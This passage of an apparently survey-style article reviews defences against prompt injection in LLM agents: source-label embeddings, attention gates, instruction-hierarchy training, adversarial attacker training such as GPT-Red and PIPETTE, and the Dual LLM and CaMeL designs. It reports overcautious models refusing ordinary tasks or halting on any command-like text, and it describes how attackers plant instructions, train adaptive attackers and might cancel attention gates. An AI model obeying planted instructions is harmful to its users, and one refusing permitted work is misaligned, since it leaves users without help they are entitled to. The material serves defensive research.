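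These rates would probably rise with a larger budget, because the attack was still improving as it ran. The attacker also only had to make the model print one word, and no model had any tools. Ordinary performance fell only slightly in most cases, and the largest loss was 4.2%, on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training. Kariyappa and Suh claim no formal guarantee.

Such a signal can get lost if the added vector is too small relative to the rest of the hidden state. With the usual small starting values for the vectors, the method worked poorly on Qwen, whose hidden states are much larger than Llama's. Starting with values five times as large fixed this.

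### Gates on attention

A label in the hidden state helps only if later layers use it. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label to change how strongly the network attends to each source. Each layer of a transformer has several units, called heads, that compute attention in parallel, and earlier research found that heads specialise, for example in copying text or following instructions. A head that specialises in following instructions could therefore give little weight to an email while another head processes its content.

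The method gives each head a small table of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention weights for one kind of token. The network then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and a planted request. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the user's request gets 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, of the attention, and the planted request gets 9%.

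Each token is classed as trusted, untrusted or template, where template tokens are role tags and similar markers. Each head needs nine gates, one for each combination of the kind of token that is reading and the kind being read. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the whole defence consists of 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 numbers. Training changes only these numbers, not the model's 70 billion parameters.

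Shilov and colleagues tested the gates on Llama-3.3-70B and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They mainly compared the gates with SecAlign, a defence that trains the model without changing its architecture, and used the same training data for both.

For one adaptive test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite planted requests until the target obeyed. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The same kind of attack succeeded 36% of the time against OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

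The figures for the gates are probably too low. Oddly, the attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time, while the one trained against SecAlign reached the 10%. Shilov and colleagues think this is likely because the first attacker almost never succeeded during training and so had little to learn from. A better training method might produce a considerably stronger attacker.

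In a second test, the attacker had full access to the weights of GPT-OSS-20B. Shilov and colleagues used another AI model to tailor an existing attack to the gates over 50 rounds. The tailored attack still reached a 50% success rate on both benchmarks they tried, but it needed about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. That increase is useful, but it won't stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

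The gates barely reduced ordinary performance. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68% without a defence and 67% with the gates on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

Results with tools were mostly good too. On AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B's attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks it completed when not under attack rose from 54% to 59%. But on AgentDyn, which tests agents in changing environments, that share fell from 34% to 18%. The other agent benchmarks did not show this loss, which is serious for a product.

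Shilov and colleagues also tried ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, with much worse results. The model with rotated embeddings scored 52% on the same MMLU-Pro test and largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, and the team tried several ways of adapting it, so careless implementation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

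They suspect the training data is the cause. All the examples were short, single-turn exchanges, and retraining every weight on them can teach the model behaviour that suits only such exchanges. If so, training ASIDE on more varied data might fix the problem. For now, the claim that rotation preserves performance holds only for small models answering one question at a time.

Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more to it. To find out why, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and point out any planted instructions. The undefended model flagged 11% of them. It flagged 28% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text switched on, but just 3% with all the gates on. The full defence makes the model less likely to obey an attack, but also less likely to warn the user about it.

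The gates also reduced role confusion. The researchers used Ye and colleagues' method and found that the gated model represented tool results more accurately as tool results, and represented planted instructions less strongly as coming from the user.

System prompts and user messages share the trusted label, so these experiments did not rank one above the other. The model's own output is also trusted, which could be a weakness in a long task because a planted instruction that the model copies into its notes would count as trusted text. Wu and colleagues, and Kariyappa and Suh, give the model's output its own label.

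A single message can have several labels. For a web-browsing benchmark, Shilov and colleagues marked the fixed parts of each site's interface as trusted and everything its users could write as untrusted. This labelling requires someone who knows the site well enough to tell the two apart.

### Stronger signals and enforced separation

Pant and colleagues hold that a network can escape the impossibility argument only if it has a mechanism that the user cannot write to and that guarantees separate behaviour. They rule out soft segment markers because these either only indicate a location or are tokens that an attacker can forge.

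That reason doesn't quite fit the designs above. An attacker can type an imitation of a role tag but can't type a rotation, because the harness controls which tokens are rotated. The better reason is that nothing forces the rest of the network to use the label. The classifier could identify rotated tokens perfectly at the first layer, yet some attacks on the same models still succeeded. Pant and colleagues' exemption for ASIDE therefore seems too generous, as the model still has to learn in training to treat data and instructions differently.

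Repeating the label at every layer makes it harder to lose, but the network may still not use it. The gates come closer to enforcement because they act on attention directly, but a gate's value is never exactly 0. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as subtracting about 2.3 from a head's score for a token, since e^2.3 is about 10. An attacker who finds wording that raises the score by 2.3 can therefore cancel the gate's effect. All four designs strengthen the signal without enforcing separation.

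An older proposal, Dearnaley's forum post *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, goes further. It attributes the vulnerability to the standard design, in which the prompt, the input and the output share one text. Some translation systems instead use an encoder–decoder, in which one network reads the source text and another writes the translation. Dearnaley suggests two encoders, one for the trusted prompt and one for the untrusted input, and a single decoder that writes the output. Some of the decoder's attention heads would read only the prompt and others only the input. Training would reward the model for obeying the prompt and penalise it for obeying instructions in the input.

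A simpler version has one encoder for the prompt and puts the input and output together in the decoder. The simplest version keeps the usual transformer and reserves one coordinate of the hidden state to mark the source, with +1 for the prompt, −1 for the input and −0.5 for the output. Later layers might overwrite that number, so the post suggests making it read-only. The read-only coordinate resembles the repeated vectors that Kariyappa and Suh tested later, except that no layer could change the number.

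Dearnaley anticipates the objection that a large enough network will learn by itself to tell data from instructions using role tags. An expert told him that two neurons are enough to work out whether a token comes before or after a tag. He replies that even a network that is right on 99.99% of inputs would not be secure. This is a fair point, but it also applies to his own design, since the decoder learns from training which encoder to obey. He concedes that supplying the label to every layer cannot ensure that the model never obeys the input.

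The post reports no experiments. Its author expects the two-encoder design to be worse at step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to follow instructions it has written for itself, and he intends it mainly for scanning suspicious text. The design only partly meets the theorem's condition, because the encoders are separate but the decoder attends freely to the outputs of both and mixes them.

A network would fully meet the condition only if the part that authorises tool calls could not attend to the email. That part could still decide to forward an invoice to the accountant because the user asked for it, but it could not make any decision that depends on the email's content, such as which of two accountants should receive the invoice. None of the four tested designs imposes this restriction.

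### Who publishes this work

The table shows where the researchers work and how far they tested each design. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Design | Authors' institutions | Largest model | Labels used | Attacks optimised against the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector (Wu and colleagues) | Zoom, Princeton | 13 | 4 | None in the main results |
| Rotation (*ASIDE*) | Universities and research institutes in Austria and Germany | 13 | 2 | None |
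| Vector at every layer (Kariyappa and Suh) | Nvidia | 8 | 3 | Gradient search |
| Attention gates (Shilov and colleagues) | Imperial College London and German research institutes | 70 | 3 | Trained attacker and gradient search |

Another design, *DRIP* (Liu, Lin and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2025), edits the representations of individual tokens.

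Company researchers have contributed a good deal to these methods. Seven of the ten people who developed the added vector worked at Zoom, and the two who developed the repeated vectors work at Nvidia. None of the authors gives an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Shilov and colleagues name only two earlier architectural methods that encode the source of the input, the added vector and the rotation.

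None of these papers names a frontier model that uses such a design. GPT-OSS-20B provides some direct evidence because its architecture is public. OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source, but Shilov and colleagues had to add the gates themselves. In its work on the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI also published results for a version of GPT-5 Mini that better handles conflicts between system, developer and user instructions.

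The most capable models are closed, so a developer could be using a source label inside one without saying so. Outsiders can't always get the details of published methods either. When Wu and colleagues asked for the training data behind an earlier paper on the instruction hierarchy, its authors said company restrictions prevented them from sharing it.

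## Training models to rank their sources

Frontier developers mostly train the model to give some sources more authority than others, rather than change the network's architecture. Architectural defences compete with this training for researchers and computing power, so the case for them depends on what they would add to a well-trained model. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its training methods, which have changed a good deal since 2024.

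### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. System messages rank first, then user messages, then the results of tool calls. OpenAI has since added developer messages between system and user messages.

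A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless, so Wallace and colleagues divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A user's instruction to become a gardening assistant is misaligned, so the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse.

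To make aligned examples, "The Instruction Hierarchy" used a language model to write requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish. Each request was split into pieces, which were placed at different levels of the hierarchy. For instance, the system message might ask for a poem, and the user might ask for Spanish. The model was then trained to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

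For misaligned examples, the target is the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In the invoice example, the model would read the stranger's email, including the planted request, and learn to reply as if the request weren't there.

They treated tasks like translation differently, because a translator should translate the text whatever it contains. To collect good answers, they ran a model with an extra warning to treat any instructions in the text as data, and discarded the answers where it obeyed those instructions anyway. They then trained the final model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it would behave as if the warning were always there.

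For web browsing, a second model learned to plant instructions in search results through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. The first model then learned to give the same answer it had given without them. This version of the hierarchy treated every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since replaced, on this data. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on attack types excluded from the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message was far less effective. The trained model kept its general capabilities but refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

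They expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and planned as one next step to explore changes to the architecture, such as special embeddings for messages at different levels. Wu and colleagues tested an idea like this later that year, but OpenAI's 2026 papers on the problem are about better training.

### Delimiters and preference pairs

Academic researchers were working on a simpler version with two levels. In 2024, Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced StruQ, which separates instructions from data with reserved delimiters. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, training it to answer as if those instructions were absent. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that such a model learns to ignore every instruction in the data, while theirs still follows those that align with higher-priority instructions.

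SecAlign, from 2025, trains on pairs of replies to the same input. One reply carries out the user's task and the other obeys the planted text. A standard formula for this kind of training compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. Let r₊ be the factor by which the good reply has become more likely since then, and r₋ the same factor for the bad reply. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

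loss = −log( r₊^β / (r₊^β + r₋^β) )

where the developer chooses the constant β. Take β = 1. At the start both factors are 1, so the loss is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss becomes −log(2/2.5), or about 0.22. StruQ's fine-tuning only makes the good reply more likely, while preference training also pushes the bad one down. This may be why preference training mostly did better in Kariyappa and Suh's experiments.

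Meta's SecAlign models apply preference training to Llama models. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with 8 billion parameters on AgentDojo. Five static attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time on average against the original Llama model and 0.8% against the trained one. An adaptive search with up to 248 attempts per task still succeeded on 12.5% of tasks (5 of 40) against the trained model, compared with 17.5% (7 of 40) against the original. The trained model also completed 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

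StruQ and the SecAlign models were trained on planted instructions written by hand or built from templates. These attacks are very similar to each other, which may be why SecAlign stopped so few of the trained attackers' attempts in Shilov and colleagues' tests.

### Tasks that a program can grade

OpenAI's next step was to generate the attacks during training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published a set of training tasks for this purpose in March 2026. They define the hierarchy as a rule about sets of responses. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranked messages allow, and C the set that satisfies the next message down. Then

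the new B is B ∩ C if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise B stays as it was.

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish and keep the PIN secret, since it can follow both instructions. It can't follow both if the user asks for the PIN, so it should follow the system message.

Taken literally, the rule would allow the planted request in the invoice example, because sending files to a stranger does not contradict the user's request to forward the invoice to the accountant. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by classing unrelated instructions as misaligned and giving tool results no authority. The order of the ranks therefore matters less against indirect injection than denying tool results any authority.

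Reinforcement learning requires a way to score each answer, and models tend to exploit faulty scoring. If another language model does the scoring, the model in training may learn to produce answers that score well instead of resisting the attack. Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as including a certain word, using a certain format or keeping a PIN secret. The tasks also had to be easy, so that a failure would show a mistake about whose instructions to follow rather than a lack of ability.

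Each task has an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model without safety training writes an attack for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model, and uses the result to revise the attack, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final attack several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the answers that passed the Python check more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

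This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, most of which are about conflicts in ordinary conversations. On an internal set of static attacks on agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes prompt injection, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

A model could do well on many of the tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. Judged on robustness alone, the model trained without these tasks would have looked slightly better, with an average of 95.7%, but its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to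 61%.

The full training had little effect on science and mathematics test scores, but it made the model somewhat less pleasant to use. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained version worked, but people made 52 attempts per task on average.

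Adding a second model to check the answers for violations cut the 11.7% to 7.1%. Other additions helped less. For example, repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, additions of this kind reduced capability more and improved robustness less, and some reduced both.

In a final test, the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to improve an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept rising as it trained.

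### Training the attacker and the defender together

He and colleagues describe automated attacks followed by retraining as common practice in industry, citing work by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind paper is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). OpenAI was already using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

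Guo and colleagues ended their paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and the defender trained at the same time. OpenAI's answer came in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that learns through self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models improve against each other. One round works like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as one email or one tool result) and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak data.
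2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out, for instance because they change a file that only the user controls.
4. The software inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
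6. Both models update their weights.

OpenAI made many of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web research, email and programming. The range of attacks can therefore grow as the models learn new tasks.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made it probe each defender. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

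GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, in a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks first, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that ability and much better with it.

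OpenAI does not release GPT-Red but uses its attacks to train its public models. For GPT-5.6, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from the training. On these held-out tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. The results show that the training carries over only partly to new situations, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because the tests are deliberately hard.

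Progress on familiar attacks was much greater. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues studied as a case of role confusion, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the newer model. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.6 has become better at tracking where text comes from or has learned to recognise this style of attack.

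Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It failed on 3.77% of indirect injections, while the two other versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Agents face indirect injections, so these higher rates matter more for them.

In tests outside OpenAI, an attacker trained by Shilov and colleagues succeeded 36% of the time against Luna, about twelve times the rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. The two tests used different tasks and methods, so the difference does not imply an error in either. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a new attacker is a better guide to what outsiders might achieve.

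OpenAI reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests by default. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". They expect each more robust model to be better for training the next attacker, which would then help train the next model.

### When more attacks do not help

He et al. tested the assumption that training a model on a larger collection of successful attacks makes it more robust. They used two published attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. They retrained the models on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

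The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack that were not used to produce either collection. The table gives the success rate of whichever kind succeeded most often.

| Model | Training | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Success rate | Attacks from PISmith | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 4,282 | 27.5% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 4,282 | 15.0% | 7,132 | 12.5% |
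| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement | 1,671 | 25.0% | 1,783 | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 1,671 | 15.0% | 1,783 | 20.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks on both models, yet its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The difference is large only in the first row (19 tasks against 11). In the other rows it is one or two of the 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 points, and the two Llama collections are almost the same size. The tasks are also unusually hard, since the researchers picked ones on which simple attacks had already broken the unprotected Qwen3-4B, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't reliably improve a defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

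He and colleagues suspect that the attacking programs repeat themselves. A program that finds a working trick can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing an old attack. OpenAI's single-defender experiments showed the same tendency.

Their own system, PIPETTE, keeps a list of the strategies found so far and pays the attacker extra for a new one. For a successful attack, the extra reward is

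1 − E

where E is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the known strategies explain the attack. A rewording of an old trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a new trick with an E of 0.2 would earn 0.8. Failed attacks earn nothing extra.

PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest success rates in all four set-ups, between 2.5% and 20%. PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either of the other programs, so size and variety increased together. A language model assigns E, and the researchers have not checked its judgements against human ones. They don't claim that lack of variety is the only reason for the earlier results.

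In the same experiments, this training also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Without any attack, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training, and between 49% and 61% after training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. A likely cause is that the models learned to stop work whenever a document contained something phrased as a command.

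Reinforcement learning usually cost less than supervised fine-tuning, but it gave one score for a whole task. An agent that ignored the attack and then gave up early got the same zero as one that obeyed the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes:

score = log( P(token | told to ignore the attack) / P(token | told to obey it) )

During training, the developer knows where the attack is and can compute both probabilities with the model itself. If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the model is told to ignore the attack and 0.1 when it is told to obey, the score is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. A negative score means that the token serves the attacker. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. After training with the complete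 method, the two models completed 65% and 41% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before, so the loss of usefulness seems avoidable, at least in small models.

The complete method also did well on larger models. An adaptive search of up to 248 attempts per task succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks against GPT-OSS-20B, even though OpenAI had trained that model on the instruction hierarchy. After PIPETTE's training, the search succeeded on 10%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate fell from 70% to 5%. However, the search used a small attacking model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might do better.

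### Why training gives no guarantee

Pant and colleagues' point about finite training applies to all these methods, however large and varied the collection of attacks. A model can have an average failure rate close to zero on the collection and still fail every time against some attack outside it.

Testing has the same limit. Suppose a model resists all of 10,000 independent test attacks. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, which excludes attacks that use a new method.

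In 2024, Wallace and colleagues presented the instruction hierarchy as a complement to controls outside the model, such as asking the user to approve certain actions.

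## Splitting planning from reading: Dual LLM and CaMeL

A harness can limit what a fooled model does by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. The Dual LLM pattern uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. CaMeL builds on this pattern by fixing the plan in advance in a program and labelling each piece of data with its source. Both designs can stop an attack without recognising it, but they make an agent less flexible.

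### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed pairing a privileged model with a quarantined one. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the text and passes it around under variable names.

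For example, if the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, having seen only that name.
3. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

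If the email contains a planted request to delete the user's mail, the quarantined model may follow the request, but it can only write text. The summary might still be false, or might persuade the user to paste private data into a website. Willison also wanted the controller to block links and images from unapproved sites, since displaying an image can send data to whoever hosts it.

As the one exception to the separation, Willison let the privileged model see an answer, such as a category, that the controller can check against a fixed list. He later described a similar design for collecting invoices, in which a sub-agent reads each file and can only answer whether the file is relevant.

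Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and makes the assistant worse to use. A single programming mistake that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

### From safe plans to safe values

In the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model chooses the steps but the quarantined model supplies some of the values. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The right steps are the same whatever the notes contain. But someone who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the assistant will then send the document there.

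Control flow is the choice and order of steps, and data flow is the movement of values between them. The Dual LLM pattern protects only the control flow. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had not noticed this flaw.

The example comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti, one of AgentDojo's designers, and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), also protects the data flow.

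In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the harness fetches any data. It writes the program in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program can also call the quarantined model, which takes a question and some text and returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.

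The interpreter attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the label records the value's sources and its permitted readers. If the program computes a value c from a and b, then c depends on everything that went into both, and only people who may read both should be able to read it:

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

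readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows the call or denies it with a reason, and the harness can refer doubtful cases to the user.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the program's protection as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool results may decide which branch of the plan runs, but they cannot add a new branch. CaMeL is meant to guarantee this whatever its policies are, and the policies then limit data flow.

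The split may also help with privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier, so it can be a smaller model running on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model then never sees the user's mail.

### The invoice example as a program

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the invoice in today's mail and forward it to the accountant, whose address is in a message she sent this morning. The privileged model might write this program:

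```
mail    = get_emails(date = "today")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which attachment is the invoice?", mail)
file    = get_attachment(mail, name)
address = ask_quarantined("What is the accountant's address?", mail)
send_email(to = address, subject = "Invoice", attachment = file)
```

Today's mail consists of three messages, from the supplier, the accountant and a stranger. Each message's permitted readers are the user and its sender, so only the user may read all three. The interpreter assigns these labels:

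| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Supplier, accountant, stranger | User |
| `name` | Supplier, accountant, stranger, quarantined model | User |
| `file` | Supplier, accountant, stranger, quarantined model | User |
| `address` | Supplier, accountant, stranger, quarantined model | User |
| "Invoice" | The program itself | Anyone |

The stranger counts as a source of `address` even when the address is correct, because the quarantined model read the stranger's message while looking for the address. The interpreter can't determine which message the address came from.

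A simple policy for sending mail could be:

```
allow send_email if
    "to" came from the user's request, or
    "to" is on the user's list of known addresses, or
    "to" is already a permitted reader of the attachment
otherwise ask the user
```

Normally, `address` contains the accountant's real address, which is on the user's list, so the interpreter sends the email. If the stranger's message contains a planted request to send the user's other files somewhere, the request has no effect, because no line of the program sends them. If the message instead gets the quarantined model to return the stranger's own address, that address fails the policy check because it is unlisted, and the interpreter stops before sending. A better program would look up the accountant in the user's contacts, so that no incoming message could affect the address.

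The stranger can still lie about which file is the invoice. Suppose the message has a fake invoice attached and the quarantined model chooses it. The recipient is still the accountant, so the policy allows the call, and she receives an invoice with the stranger's bank details. The labels don't help because the genuine invoice would have had the same ones.

A more careful program could query each message separately, so that every attachment kept its own sender's label. The policy could then require that invoices come from a known supplier. This would stop the stranger's fake invoice, but not one sent from the supplier's hacked account.

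### Results on AgentDojo

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues quoted CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. With CaMeL, GPT-4o completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded. In their own runs without a defence, it completed 83.0%, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Under attack, GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks with CaMeL (54.5%) than without a defence (50.0%), probably because a hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task.

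Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, and others later measured lower utility. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of the released code completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers consider such cases out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

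On the same test, a much simpler defence looked better than CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent read them. No attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. However, they concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and built stronger ones. A static test doesn't measure CaMeL's main advantage, which is that it protects the plan however an attack is worded.

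Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models, with AgentDojo's tools divided among two to four sub-agents and an orchestrator that receives the user's request and delegates the work. Dividing the tools this way barely changed the difficulty of the tasks. The table shows results, in per cent, for ordinary agents and for agents that each run CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks solved, no CaMeL | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
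|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. It solved 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

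The two newest models therefore lost much less utility than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But CaMeL had almost nothing to prevent, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. The newer models also didn't always lose less utility. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate by 5 points but Fable 5's by 21, more than GPT-4.1 lost.

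Small models do far worse with CaMeL. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it on 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. On average, the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4% without a defence. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against one model with 2.6 billion parameters.

Many of the small models could not reliably write a working program. Granite-4.2-8B did worst, ending up without a runnable program in 68% of its attempts. An agent with no program to run is safe from prompt injection but does nothing for the user.

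Failed programs also increase token use, because the harness has the model repair them up to ten times. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per attempt, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. It also completed fewer tasks under attack (27.2% compared with 50.2%), so it used about six times as many tokens per completed task. The overhead is probably smaller with a model that writes good programs. In tests by CaMeL's designers, the median task took 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens that an undefended agent used.

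### Plans made before reading

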